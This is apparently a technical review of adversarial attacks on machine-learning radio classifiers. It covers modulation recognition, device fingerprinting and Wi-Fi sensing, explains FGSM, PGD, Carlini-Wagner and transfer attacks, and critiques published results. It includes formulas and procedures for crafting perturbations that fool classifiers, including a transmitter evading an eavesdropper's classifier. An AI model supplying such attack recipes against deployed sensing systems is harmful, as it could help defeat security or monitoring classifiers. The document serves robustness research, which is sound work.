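Convenience probably explains much of the rest. Researchers who train their own classifier already have the weights, and the software that computed gradients for training can compute them for an attack. Real systems are much harder to study because few are open to researchers and realistic copies are difficult to build, as Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. The convenience of white-box tests is not evidence that they resemble real attacks.

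### The ordering argument

A classifier that withstands the best possible white-box attack will also withstand any black-box attack. Researchers often say this about white-box attacks in general, but tests almost never use the best possible one.

Fix a classifier, a set of labelled test signals and a set S of allowed perturbations, for example all those with a PNR of at most −10 dB. An attack is any rule that uses what the attacker knows to choose a perturbation from S for each signal. Let Acc(a) be the share of signals that the classifier still labels correctly under attack a. For an attacker with knowledge K, define

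A*(K, S) = the smallest Acc(a) over all attacks a that are possible with knowledge K

This is the accuracy left by the best attack open to that attacker. Now give the attacker more knowledge. Every attack that was possible before is still possible, since the attacker can ignore the new information. As Gilmer and colleagues put it, a more powerful adversary "can always mimic a weaker one". The smallest value over a larger collection of attacks cannot be higher, so

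A*(white, S) ≤ A*(black, S)

If the best white-box attack leaves a classifier with 70% accuracy, no black-box attack with the same perturbations can lower its accuracy further. But a classifier could keep 70% accuracy against every black-box attack and still fall to 5% against an attacker who has the weights.

Researchers do not measure A*, however. They run a particular attack and measure the accuracy M that it leaves. That attack is one of those over which A* is the minimum, so M can only be equal to A* or higher:

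M(white) ≥ A*(white, S)

M(black) ≥ A*(black, S)

These inequalities do not say whether M(white) is above or below A*(black, S). Suppose the four values for some classifier are as follows:

| Attack | Accuracy left | Do the researchers know this value? |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible white-box attack | 20% | No |
| Best possible black-box attack | 45% | No |
| White-box attack they ran | 60% | Yes |
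| Black-box attack they ran | 70% | Yes |

Suppose a classifier's accuracy is 60% under a white-box attack but 45% under the best black-box attack. Researchers who ran only the white-box test would be wrong to conclude that a less informed attacker cannot push accuracy below 60%, because the white-box attack they used was weak.

How wrong the minimum can be depends on how far the attack falls short of the best one. If g = M(white) − A*(white, S), then

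A*(black, S) ≥ M(white) − g

In the example g is 40 points, so the test guarantees only that a black-box attacker leaves at least 20% accuracy. If the researchers had good evidence that g was no more than 5 points, a measured 60% would guarantee at least 55%. Without some limit on g, the measured figure guarantees nothing about black-box attackers. A low white-box figure doesn't show that black-box attackers will succeed, because their best attack may leave accuracy much higher.

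A certificate avoids the problem by bounding accuracy from below. It guarantees that the classifier labels certain signals correctly under every perturbation in S, so certified accuracy can't exceed A*(white, S). It is also a valid lower bound on accuracy against less informed attackers. Schwinn and colleagues describe attacks and certificates as two bounds on the same unknown quantity, and say that the gap between them is usually large.

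The ordering also helps researchers check the test. If a classifier scores higher under the white-box attack than under the black-box one, the white-box attack was not the best available, because the attacker could have run the black-box attack instead. Gilmer and colleagues call this "hardness inversion" and treat it as a sign of an incomplete evaluation. Researchers can partly repair the result by counting a signal as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly under both attacks. Suppose that, of 100 signals, the classifier labels 60 correctly under the white-box attack, 50 under the black-box attack and 40 under both. The white-box robust accuracy is then at most 40%, since an attacker with the model can try both perturbations on each signal and use whichever works.

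### Same model, same inputs, same perturbations

The ordering argument applies to attackers who face the same classifier, but Usama and colleagues ran their white-box attack on a neural network and the attacks described as black-box on other kinds of classifier. A difference between those results could come from the attacker's knowledge or from the models, so it is weak evidence about the effect of either.

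The test signals also have to be the same. Average accuracy over all SNRs from −20 to 18 dB is not comparable with accuracy at 10 dB alone. Carlini and colleagues also mention that some papers count an attack as successful only if the classifier was right before the attack, while others count any change of label. A signal that was already misclassified can therefore raise the success rate in one paper and be left out of another.

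The set of perturbations S causes the most trouble. Gilmer and colleagues tested an image classifier for handwritten digits that nobody had broken under its stated rule, which allowed each pixel to change by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. They ignored the rule and altered the background freely while leaving the digit readable, and accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a straight line across the image at a random angle took a median of six tries to cause an error and required no knowledge of the weights, architecture or training data. These results don't contradict the ordering argument, because the attackers who knew less were allowed to change more.

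A radio attacker can use perturbations outside S by transmitting with more power than the test allowed. A white-box result at a PNR of −10 dB therefore gives no guarantee against a black-box attacker at 0 dB. The channel may also limit which perturbations can reach the receiver. If all of those lie within S, the white-box minimum still applies, but it may be much too pessimistic.

Strictly, the white-box attacker must also know everything that the other attacker knows, but Ge and colleagues note that it may not know the training data. This is harmless in a standard test on stored signals, because an attacker with the exact input, its label, the weights and unlimited computing time could check every perturbation in S without the training data. It matters more over the air, where the attacker lacks the exact input and may need good examples of typical signals.

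### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Gilmer and colleagues surveyed more than fifty papers on defences against small perturbations and found that almost none described a realistic threat at length. A popular example was an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to fool a self-driving car. Knocking the sign over would be easier, require no knowledge of machine learning, and work against any model.

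In a "test set attack", the attacker changes nothing and hopes that the classifier gets the input wrong. Any classifier that makes errors is vulnerable to this, and a defence that lowers accuracy on unmodified inputs makes it more vulnerable. Similarly, an operator who wants a signal to be misidentified could transmit it using QAM64, which classifiers often mistake for QAM16.

This criticism is mainly about which perturbations are allowed, and only secondarily about what the attacker knows. Gilmer and colleagues also say that full knowledge of the model may be unrealistic in some cases, such as a social media site that bans an attacker after the first forbidden upload. How well the criticism applies to radio depends on who is attacking. Someone who interferes with another person's transmission cannot choose the original signal and has limited power to change it. This is close to the setting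 for which Gilmer and colleagues could not find a convincing example in image recognition. The two radio defence papers compared above instead describe a military transmitter that perturbs its own signal so that an eavesdropper misidentifies the modulation. The criticism applies fully to this case because the transmitter could simply choose a different modulation.

One of Gilmer's co-authors, Ian Goodfellow, disagreed with part of the argument, and the paper includes his dissent. He thinks the number of errors matters less for security than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against many models. By that standard, errors that small perturbations predictably cause are worse than the same number of scattered errors.

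To find out what attackers do, Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples or gradients. A security company then gave them data from a working phishing detector, which had produced uncertain results for roughly 9,000 phishing pages in July 2022. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data, and in a small sample of the rest, the attackers had used decades-old tricks.

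This is decent evidence that low-effort methods are common. It is weaker evidence that gradient attacks are absent, because a successful one might have made the detector confidently wrong, and the page would then not be among those the detector was uncertain about. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that attackers may compute gradients and call for better forensic methods. Their evidence also comes from phishing and spam, where attackers have many easy alternatives and can easily try again.

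Their other cases concern the system around the model and the cost of an attack. Facebook's spam detector had four layers, and the first ones blocked large-scale activity, such as repeated queries, before it reached the deep-learning model. In a 2021 contest to fool phishing detectors, the winning team needed 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Query counts therefore don't measure the time people spend on an attack. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend threat models based on the attacker's total cost, and see value in defences that stop only poorly informed attackers, because such attackers are more common.

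They also point out that some machine-learning systems are invisible to the attacker, who gets no usable feedback and may not even know that a model is involved. An eavesdropper's modulation classifier fits this description well, because the transmitter may never find out whether the perturbation worked.

Researchers still disagree about how well gradient attacks represent real ones. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on systems that detect network intrusions, calls gradient attacks a powerful research tool but impractical in the field, where attackers don't have the model and outsiders cannot query it. It concludes that the drawbacks of most defences against them outweigh the benefits. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) accepts that attackers on a malware detector might not use gradients either, but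 assumes that they would search in a similar way, trying random changes and keeping the best ones. If so, a gradient attack could still stand in for a slower real one. This assumption is not an experimental result, but it is plausible for an attacker who can test many files. It is a rather poor fit for a radio attacker who gets no feedback.

Black-box tests can also be unrealistic. Published success rates for black-box attacks on image classifiers exceed 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* found these attacks less effective against commercial cloud services and attributed the difference to several common experimental mistakes.

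### A worst case is not a forecast

The best reply to these objections is that a white-box test measures how much accuracy a classifier can lose within a stated budget, which doesn't depend on whether anyone ever attempts the attack. Carlini and colleagues accept that the right method depends on the purpose. Someone protecting a spam filter from outsiders who cannot see the model needs a different test from someone measuring the worst case for a car's vision system. The objections are valid against papers that cite a real threat as motivation, test only the white-box case, and present the result as the risk from that threat.

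Carlini and colleagues say that a model that fails against small perturbations will almost certainly fail under more realistic threat models too. This is reasonable for images, where a realistic attacker can usually make larger changes than the test allows, but doubtful for radio. A realistic radio attacker may have more power, but often lacks the exact input and has to send the perturbation through an unknown channel.

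How often attacks happen is a separate quantity, and a decision about a defence needs both. Suppose a share q of signals comes under attack. The expected accuracy is

(1 − q) × accuracy without attack + q × accuracy under attack

An undefended classifier might have 80% accuracy on ordinary signals and 10% on attacked ones, while a defended one has 76% and 40%. The defence lowers accuracy by 4 points on ordinary signals and raises it by 30 on attacked ones. If a fraction q of signals is attacked, the defence improves overall accuracy when 30q > 4(1 − q), or when q exceeds 4/34, about 12%. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar calculation for an image classifier, where one defence was worthwhile only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

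The white-box figures apply in this formula only if the attackers have the model. If they don't, the undefended classifier's accuracy under attack may be well above 10%. The defence would then add less accuracy, and a larger share of signals would have to be attacked to justify using it.

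## How is a white-box attack computed, and how much accuracy does it remove?

An attacker who has the weights can search for the perturbation that raises the loss most within a fixed budget, or for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. Both problems are hard to solve exactly for a neural network, so researchers use approximations, and the better ones take more computing time. The main methods date from 2014 to 2018, and a 2025 paper on modulation classifiers, *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift*, still describes the same set.

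### One step along the gradient

The fast gradient method replaces the loss near the signal x by a straight-line approximation:

L(x + r) ≈ L(x) + r · g

Here g is the gradient ∇x L, and r · g means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Among all perturbations with a Euclidean norm of ε, the one that makes r · g largest points along the gradient:

r = ε g / ‖g‖

where ‖g‖ is the Euclidean norm of g. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss for the desired class and steps in the opposite direction, because a lower loss makes that class more likely. Either way, the attack needs only one gradient calculation.

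*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced a version that limits the change to any single entry instead of the total energy. The best perturbation then changes every entry by the full amount, up or down according to the sign of the gradient:

r = ε sign(g)

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every entry of the input by the same amount, in the direction given by the sign of the gradient. This makes sense for images, where the limit applies to each pixel. For radio it wastes some power, because it changes the entries that hardly affect the loss as much as those that affect it most. If the gradient's entries follow a normal distribution, FGSM raises the approximate loss only 80% as much as a step of the same power along the gradient itself, equivalent to losing about 2 dB.

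A linear classifier shows why such perturbations do so much more harm than noise. Suppose it takes 256 inputs, computes the score w · x + b and chooses a class by the sign of the score. A perturbation r changes the score by w · r. If r has norm ε and points along w, the change is ε‖w‖. If r points in a random direction, the change is ε‖w‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between r and w. In 256 dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to w, and cos² θ averages 1/256, so the typical size of cos θ is 1/16. The perturbation along the gradient therefore moves the score 16 times as far:

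20 log₁₀ 16 ≈ 24 dB

Random noise needs 256 times the power of a white-box perturbation to move the score as far in a typical case. Even then it is unreliable, because half of all random perturbations push the score away from the boundary. If the white-box perturbation is just strong enough to cause an error, only about one in six random perturbations with 256 times its power would also cause one.

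Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a general version of this result. For a linear classifier with d inputs, the norm of the random noise needed to change the label is about √d times that of the smallest adversarial perturbation. They extended the proof to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundaries are nearly flat.

### Searching for the shortest step

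With a fixed step size, the fast gradient method often uses more power than it needs. Sadeghi and Larsson therefore designed an algorithm that looks for the smallest sufficient step:

1. For each of the 11 classes, compute the gradient of the loss for that class at the original signal, and scale it to a length of one.
2. Step against this gradient, which makes the class more likely, and find the shortest step that changes the label.
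3. Of the 11 results, keep the shortest.

The second stage uses bisection, which repeatedly halves the range in which the answer can lie. If the longest permitted step is 1, the algorithm first tries 0.5. If that causes an error, it tries 0.25; if not, it tries 0.75. Ten halvings locate the answer to within 0.001, so the whole search takes 11 gradient calculations and about 110 checks of the label.

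The class chosen in the first stage only sets the direction of the step, and the search accepts any wrong label. The attack also tries the true class, which is harmless because a step that makes the correct label more likely will rarely change the prediction.

The algorithm only roughly approximates the smallest perturbation. It computes each gradient only once, so it searches along 11 straight lines and misses any shorter perturbation between them. Bisection also assumes that if a step causes an error, longer steps in the same direction will too. In *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications*, Flowers, Buehrer and Headley describe a QAM16 signal for which this assumption nearly failed. At the highest perturbation powers, the classifier chose QAM64 only narrowly over the correct answer, so more power had made the attack less effective. A one-step attack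 that always uses the full budget can have the same problem, which researchers can guard against by also trying shorter steps.

### Projected gradient descent

A gradient is accurate only near the point where the attacker computed it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes a short step, computes a new gradient at the perturbed signal and repeats. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) gives a general formula, which for the Euclidean norm becomes

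r(new) = Π( r(old) + η g / ‖g‖ )

where g is now the gradient at x + r(old), η is the length of each step, and Π is the projection, which keeps the perturbation within the budget. If the norm is at most ε, the projection changes nothing. Otherwise it scales the perturbation down until the norm equals ε. With a budget of 1, for example, the perturbation (0.9, 0.8) has a norm of 1.20, so the projection shrinks it to (0.75, 0.66). The more common version, which *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls the standard benchmark attack, steps by the sign of the gradient and limits each entry separately.

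Attackers usually run PGD from several random starting points within the budget and keep the most damaging result. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) tried 100,000 starting points per image and found that they led to similar losses. It therefore argued that a model able to withstand PGD should withstand any attack based only on gradients. That finding comes from the networks tested and doesn't hold for every defended classifier.

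Several variants differ only in how they choose the next step. The momentum iterative method combines each new gradient with earlier ones. Auto-PGD (APGD) halves the step size when progress stalls and returns the best perturbation it found.

Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Threats of Adversarial Attacks in DNN-Based Modulation Recognition*, compared FGSM with three iterative attacks on a modified VT-CNN2, using the RML2016.10a dataset and the same limit on the change to each entry. Averaged over 11 SNR levels, the iterative attacks left accuracy about 10% lower than FGSM did, so a test that used only FGSM would have overstated this classifier's robustness by at least that much. The three iterative attacks gave similar results, though the momentum method was slightly more effective at an SNR of 10 dB and a plain iterative method was at −8 dB.

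FGSM's success rate also varied with the modulation. Among signals the classifier had labelled correctly, the attack succeeded against at most 40% of AM-SSB, PAM4 and GFSK signals, but against 60% or more of QAM16, QAM64 and WBFM signals. Classifiers tend to confuse the last three even without an attack. Lin and colleagues found more generally that the attack succeeded more often on modulations for which the classifier was less confident.

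### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, looked for the smallest perturbation that makes a classifier choose a particular class t. The condition "the label is t" is either true or false, so it has no useful gradient. They replaced it with a quantity f that falls gradually to zero as the attack approaches success, and minimised

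‖r‖² + c f(x + r)

The first term keeps the perturbation small and the second pushes the label towards t. In their main attack, f is the highest score among the other classes minus the score of class t, or zero if t is already ahead:

f(x + r) = max( max Z_i − Z_t , 0 ), with i running over all classes except t

Z_i is the raw score of class i for the perturbed signal. An attacker who wants a more confident error can replace the zero with a negative number, so that the minimisation continues until the score of class t leads by a chosen margin.

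The constant c sets the balance between keeping the perturbation small and causing a misclassification. If c is too small, minimizing the objective leaves the signal almost unchanged and the attack fails. If c is too large, the attack succeeds but uses more power than necessary, so Carlini and Wagner search for the smallest value that works. For an untargeted attack, one can run the method for every wrong class and take the smallest perturbation.

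They tested the sign-based attacks on images of handwritten digits, each with a randomly chosen wrong digit as the target. FGSM found a perturbation of any size that worked for only 42% of images. An iterative version of FGSM succeeded on all of them, as did Carlini and Wagner's own attack, which needed slightly smaller changes. The extra success takes far more computing:

| Method | What it looks for | Gradient calculations per input |
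|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient method or FGSM | Highest loss within the budget | 1 |
| Sadeghi and Larsson's search | Shortest step that causes an error | 11 |
| APGD, as in the Wi-Fi tests below | Highest loss within the budget | 500 (100 steps from each of 5 starting points) |
| Carlini-Wagner, as in their comparison of objectives | Smallest perturbation that produces the chosen label | 200,000 (10,000 steps for each of 20 values of c) |

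### Scores or probabilities

Usama and colleagues used the Carlini-Wagner attack on modulation classifiers, apparently for the first time. Their formula for f looks the same as Carlini and Wagner's, but they say that Z is the softmax function. Softmax is the last operation in the network, which turns the raw scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(Z_i) / (exp(Z_1) + exp(Z_2) + … )

The class with the highest score also has the highest probability, so f reaches zero at the same signals whichever version the attacker uses. The difference lies in the slope that guides the search. Suppose there are only two classes, and the true class leads the target by a gap of D in raw scores. With scores, f equals D, so its slope with respect to D is always 1. With probabilities, f is p_true − p_t, and its slope is 2 × p_true × p_t, which becomes tiny when the classifier is confident:

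| Gap in scores | Probability of the true class | Slope using scores | Slope using probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 1 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 1 | 0.013 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 1 | 0.00009 |
| 20 | 99.9999998% | 1 | 0.000000004 |

When the prediction is confident, the slope is so small that the attack needs a huge value of c to start. In extreme cases, the computer rounds the slope to zero and the attack never starts. Otherwise, the slope rises steeply as the perturbed signal approaches the boundary, and with the same c, the size of the perturbation no longer affects the attack.

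Carlini and Wagner tested their attack on handwritten digits, using either the classifier's scores or its probabilities. The attack always succeeded with scores. With probabilities and the same search method, it succeeded on 80% of images for the easiest target class, 44% for a random target and 18% for the hardest.

Usama and colleagues may have described the attack incorrectly. Their success condition is also garbled, because it equates the value of the objective function with a class label. If they ran Carlini and Wagner's published code, the attack would have used the raw scores, but if they programmed the formula as described, it may have failed on many confidently classified signals, making their classifier look more robust than it was.

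### From a power ratio to a step size

FGSM takes a step size ε, but radio engineers want to state the budget as a ratio of powers. Flowers and colleagues derived a conversion that uses the signal-to-perturbation ratio, which is the PSR with its sign reversed.

FGSM changes the in-phase part of each sample by ε and the quadrature part by ε, which adds an energy of ε² + ε² = 2ε². With 8 samples per symbol, the perturbation has an energy of 16ε² per symbol. Flowers and colleagues scale the signal so that each symbol has an average energy of 1. For a ratio of R decibels and N samples per symbol, this gives

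ε = √( 10^(−R/10) / (2N) )

At 10 dB and 8 samples per symbol,

ε = √(0.1 / 16) ≈ 0.079

The step size depends on how the signal is scaled. An energy of 1 per symbol is an average power of 1/8 per sample. Rescaling the signal and perturbation together to an average signal power of 1 per sample increases the step size from 0.079 to about 0.22. Step sizes from different papers are therefore comparable only if the signals have the same scale. Lin and colleagues, for instance, describe steps of 0.001 and 0.002 without giving a power ratio, so their attack is not necessarily weaker than one with a step of 0.079.

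Flowers and colleagues compare their step of 0.079 with the 0.007 needed in a well-known attack on a photograph of a panda. They note that the image network had at least 196,608 inputs, while theirs had 256. In a linear model, changing every input by a fixed amount moves the score further when there are more inputs, so part of this difference is expected.

### Results for modulation classifiers

All the results in the rest of this section assume direct access, meaning that the researchers add the perturbation at the classifier's input.

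Sadeghi and Larsson ran their search on VT-CNN2 and RML2016.10a at three SNR levels. The classifier got every signal wrong at all three once the perturbation was about as strong as the noise (a PNR of about 0 dB). This is strong evidence that the classifier had almost no robustness to perturbations of that strength, since finding a damaging perturbation proves that one exists. Perturbations ten or more times weaker than the noise still reduced accuracy considerably. These results don't show how much of the damage comes from the choice of direction, because Sadeghi and Larsson compared only their universal attack, and not this one, with ordinary noise of the same power.

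Flowers and colleagues compared FGSM with Gaussian noise. They trained a network similar to VT-CNN2, but with wider filters, on RML2016.10a and tested it without adding channel noise. Even at a signal-to-perturbation ratio of 30 dB, where the perturbation has a thousandth of the signal's power, FGSM reduced accuracy more than Gaussian noise did. At 10 dB, it pushed accuracy below random guessing, which is about 9% for 11 classes. Gaussian noise had to be 8 dB stronger, or about six times as powerful, to reduce accuracy as much.

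The linear example predicted a gap of 24 dB, and several things it leaves out could explain the difference:

- FGSM uses power less efficiently than a step along the gradient itself, which might account for about 2 dB.
- A real network is not linear. At 10 dB the perturbation has almost a third of the signal's amplitude, and a gradient computed at the original signal may be a poor guide that far away. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the networks it examined were markedly less linear along the FGSM direction than along random ones.
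- The linear classifier has one boundary, whereas noise can push a real signal across the boundary with any of ten other classes. Strong noise also hides real differences between modulations.
- The example compares how far one signal's score moves. The experiment compares average accuracy over many signals, some of which lie much closer to a boundary than others.

Flowers and colleagues did not measure these effects separately, but curvature probably isn't the whole explanation. For 256 inputs, the proof by Fawzi and colleagues requires the boundary's radius of curvature to be more than a thousand times the signal's distance from the boundary. Even so, their experiments on image networks agreed closely with the √d rule. But they measured the smallest perturbation that changes each label, which a single FGSM step does not find. An iterative attack on the radio classifier would probably have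 widened the 8 dB gap.

In the same paper, Flowers and colleagues tested whether longer recordings make a classifier safer. They trained three copies of the network on a new synthetic dataset of five modulations, using inputs of 128, 256 and 512 samples. Without an attack, the longest input gave the best accuracy at every SNR. Under FGSM, the 256-sample network overtook it once the signal-to-perturbation ratio fell below 55 dB, a level at which the perturbation is still extremely weak. Below 15 dB the ranking reversed completely, and the 128-sample network was the most accurate. They attribute this to longer recordings also letting in more of the perturbation's energy. That is plausible, but they trained only one network of each length, and the networks with longer inputs probably also had more weights, so the experiment does not isolate the cause.

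They also tested single signals as the perturbation grew. The classifier labeled a BPSK signal correctly until the ratio fell to about 15 dB, but it mislabeled a QAM16 signal at about 30 dB, when the perturbation was roughly 30 times weaker. One signal of each kind doesn't establish a general rule, but the result agrees with Lin and colleagues' finding that QAM16 is among the easier modulations to attack. The classifier still identified the perturbed BPSK signal as one of the modulations that vary phase or strength, not as a frequency-switching or analog one. A targeted attack across these families would presumably need more power.

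Usama and colleagues tested more kinds of classifier than anyone else discussed here, but their results are the hardest to use. They used the 160,000 digitally modulated signals in RML2016.10a to train nine classifiers: a neural network, nearest neighbours, a support vector machine, naive Bayes, linear discriminant analysis, a decision tree, a random forest and two boosting methods. Only the neural network faced a white-box attack, so the results for the other eight come from transferred attacks.

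The paper gives the accuracies only in a figure, and its text describes the outcome as a clear drop. It also doesn't report the size of the perturbations. This is a serious omission for a Carlini-Wagner attack, which has no fixed budget and can keep increasing the perturbation until it succeeds, so its main result is how small the perturbation can be. Without the perturbation size, a low accuracy doesn't show whether the neural network was unusually fragile or the perturbations unusually strong.

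### Device fingerprinting

Ma, Zhang and colleagues later attacked another kind of radio classifier, networks that identify devices, in *White-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2023). The team extended this work in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025), for which they recorded ten transmitters using LoRa, a long-range, low-power radio standard, with a receiver two metres away in an office. Each transmitter supplied 36,000 packets for training.

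They trained a convolutional network (CNN) and two recurrent networks, an LSTM and a GRU, which process a recording as a sequence. All three identified more than 92% of packets correctly without an attack. These are the white-box results:

| Model | Attack | Goal | PSR | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | FGSM | Any error | −54 dB | 87.2% |
| CNN | PGD | Any error | −54 dB | 96.2% |
| CNN | PGD | Any error | −30 dB | 94.8% |
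| LSTM and GRU | FGSM and PGD | Any error | −40 dB | Close to 100% |
| CNN | PGD | One chosen device | −30 dB | 21.3% |
| CNN | PGD | One chosen device | −25 dB | 71.6% |
| CNN | PGD | One chosen device | −5 dB | 98.9% |

At −30 dB, PGD reduced the CNN's accuracy from 97.6% to 5.2%. White noise of the same power had hardly any effect.

According to the paper, success rises with the PSR, but PGD's success against the CNN is higher at −54 dB than at −30 dB, although the perturbation is about 250 times weaker. One of these two figures may be a mistake, so the result at −54 dB needs confirmation. The printed PGD algorithm also appears to contain an error, because it computes the gradient at the original signal in every step, which would amount to repeating FGSM. However, the team used a standard software library and PGD did better than FGSM, so the error is probably only in the text.

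If the test packets come equally from all ten devices, about 10% belong to the chosen device and should get its label without any attack. A targeted success rate of 21.3% is then only about 11 points above that baseline, while 71.6% is a large effect.

These PSR values also aren't directly comparable with those for modulation classifiers, because the team added the perturbation to a spectrogram (a chart of the signal's frequencies over time) after removing most of the channel's influence from it. A PSR of −30 dB in that spectrogram doesn't mean that an attacker could succeed by transmitting with a thousandth of the signal's power.

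### Wi-Fi sensing

Wi-Fi sensing uses the way people's bodies alter a Wi-Fi channel to recognise what they are doing or who they are. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes tested five kinds of network on two groups of datasets. NTU-Fi comes from a laboratory, and CSI-Bench from commercial devices in real homes and offices. The white-box attack was APGD, at four signal-to-perturbation ratios. The average success rates were:

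| Ratio | Activity, NTU-Fi | Activity, CSI-Bench | Identity, NTU-Fi | Identity, CSI-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 dB | 3.0% | 13.2% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 20 dB | 34.5% | 47.7% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 10 dB | 58.9% | 59.2% | 11.4% | 1.4% |
| 5 dB | 64.8% | 69.4% | 17.6% | 13.4% |

The results behind these averages vary widely between models and settings, with standard deviations of up to 46 percentage points. The 3.0% for activity on NTU-Fi at 40 dB is about the same as the models' error rate without an attack. If that 3.0% includes recordings the models already misclassified, the attack caused almost no new errors at that budget.

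Gopalakrishnan and Hailes conclude that activity recognition is much more vulnerable than identification. Their experiment can't establish this, because they used untargeted attacks for activity recognition and targeted attacks for identification. Causing a particular error is harder than causing any error, as the fingerprinting results show, so the choice of attack could account for much of the difference. An untargeted attack on the identification models would settle the question.

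Half of the tests added constraints meant to imitate a real channel, such as forcing the perturbation to vary smoothly over time and frequency. The constraints cut the attack's average success rate on activity recognition from 53.5% to 27.1% on NTU-Fi and from 75.4% to 19.3% on CSI-Bench. They also slowed the attack. For one recurrent network on CSI-Bench, the time to compute a perturbation rose from 11.5 to 47.3 milliseconds, and the success rate fell from 98.4% to 30.3%.

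For identity on CSI-Bench, the attack's success rate rose from 2.2% without the constraints to 5.4% with them. Constraints can only reduce the set of perturbations available to an attacker, so the unconstrained attack must have missed some that work.

The models also differed widely. These are success rates averaged over all budgets, with and without constraints:

| Model | Activity, NTU-Fi | Activity, CSI-Bench | Identity, NTU-Fi | Identity, CSI-Bench |
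|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP (fully connected) | 4.2% | 29.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| LeNet (small convolutional) | 45.6% | 50.2% | 33.2% | 5.6% |
| BiLSTM (recurrent) | 33.3% | 49.4% | 2.6% | 4.9% |
| ResNet18 (deep convolutional) | 57.8% | 63.0% | 1.1% | 8.0% |
| TimeSformer (attention-based) | 60.6% | 45.2% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The MLP has the lowest attack success rate in every column, and Gopalakrishnan and Hailes take this as evidence that simple architectures are more robust. Another of their results casts doubt on this for activity recognition on NTU-Fi. The white-box attack's success rate against the MLP averaged 4.2% over four budgets, so it was at most 16.8% at any one of them. But a single universal perturbation, computed at 10 dB and added to every recording, fooled the MLP 34.3% of the time. An attacker who can tailor the perturbation to each recording should do at least as well.

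The universal attack's result was at least twice as high, most likely because APGD worked poorly on this model. If so, the MLP is much less robust than the 4.2% suggests. The budgets also differed slightly, because the universal attack's limit depends on the average strength of the recordings, so weak recordings received a relatively stronger perturbation. That difference probably doesn't explain so large a gap.

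## What happens when the attacker does not know the model or the input?

An attacker without the target's weights can compute the perturbation on a surrogate model instead. The attack transfers if the perturbation also makes the target misclassify the signal. Training a surrogate requires labelled signals of the right kind and a guess at the architecture, but no access to the target.

How well a perturbation transfers depends partly on how closely the gradients of the two networks agree. In the straight-line approximation behind the fast gradient method, a perturbation of norm ε along the surrogate's gradient raises the target's loss by

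ε ‖g‖ cos φ

where g is the target's gradient and φ is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker with the target's weights has cos φ = 1. If cos φ is 0.5, the same effect takes twice the amplitude, or 6 dB more power. A random direction in 256 dimensions typically costs 24 dB, so even a rather poor surrogate should do much better than noise.

### Removing knowledge of the model

Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler (2024), in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based Classifiers of Wireless Signals*, attacked VT-CNN2 on RML2016.10a and several protocol classifiers, which decide whether a recording of 512 I/Q samples is Wi-Fi, LTE (a 4G standard) or 5G. They compared the white-box attacker with five others, none of whom has the weights:

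- A1 knows everything about the network and its training except the random seed, which sets the starting weights.
- A2 knows the number, type and order of the layers, but not their sizes.
- A3 knows whether the network is convolutional or recurrent. The surrogate usually has one layer too few.
- A4 doesn't know even that, and attacks a recurrent network using a convolutional surrogate, or the reverse.
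- Atr knows the architecture but trains on different recordings.

An earlier paper by the same team, Krunz, Zhang and Ditzler (2022), in *Application of adversarial machine learning in protocol and modulation misclassification*, gives accuracies for a recurrent protocol classifier under FGSM. The PSR values below come from the 2024 paper, which used the same step sizes:

| What the attacker lacks | PSR −24 dB | PSR −15 dB | PSR −10 dB |
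|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (white-box) | 62.0% | 28.7% | 10.8% |
| Seed (A1) | 63.5% | 31.9% | 16.0% |
| Layer sizes (A2) | 84.2% | 49.8% | 21.4% |
| Number of layers (A3) | 82.7% | 48.5% | 19.8% |
| Type of network (A4) | 83.8% | 58.7% | 42.3% |
| Training data (Atr) | 86.0% | 47.0% | 33.2% |
| Random noise instead of an attack | 91.7% | 91.4% | 90.5% |

Changing only the seed weakens the attack at every budget, by 1.4 to 5.2 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues measured a difference of 6.9 points at a PSR of −12 dB. They seem to have trained only one surrogate for this comparison, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

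Knowledge of the model matters most when the perturbation is weak. At −24 dB, the white-box attack lowers accuracy by 30 points more than noise does, and the attacker with the wrong layer sizes achieves only a quarter of that. At −10 dB, the same attacker does 87% as much damage as the white-box attack. A strong perturbation probably pushes the signal past the decision boundaries of many similar networks, so it matters less which one the attacker used.

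At −24 dB, using different training data weakened the attack more than using the wrong type of network, which is odd because the attacker's recordings contained the same transmissions at the same SNR and differed only in their noise. On a convolutional protocol classifier, Zhang and colleagues found that different training data weakened the attack little more than a different seed did. The effect of training data therefore seems to depend on the target.

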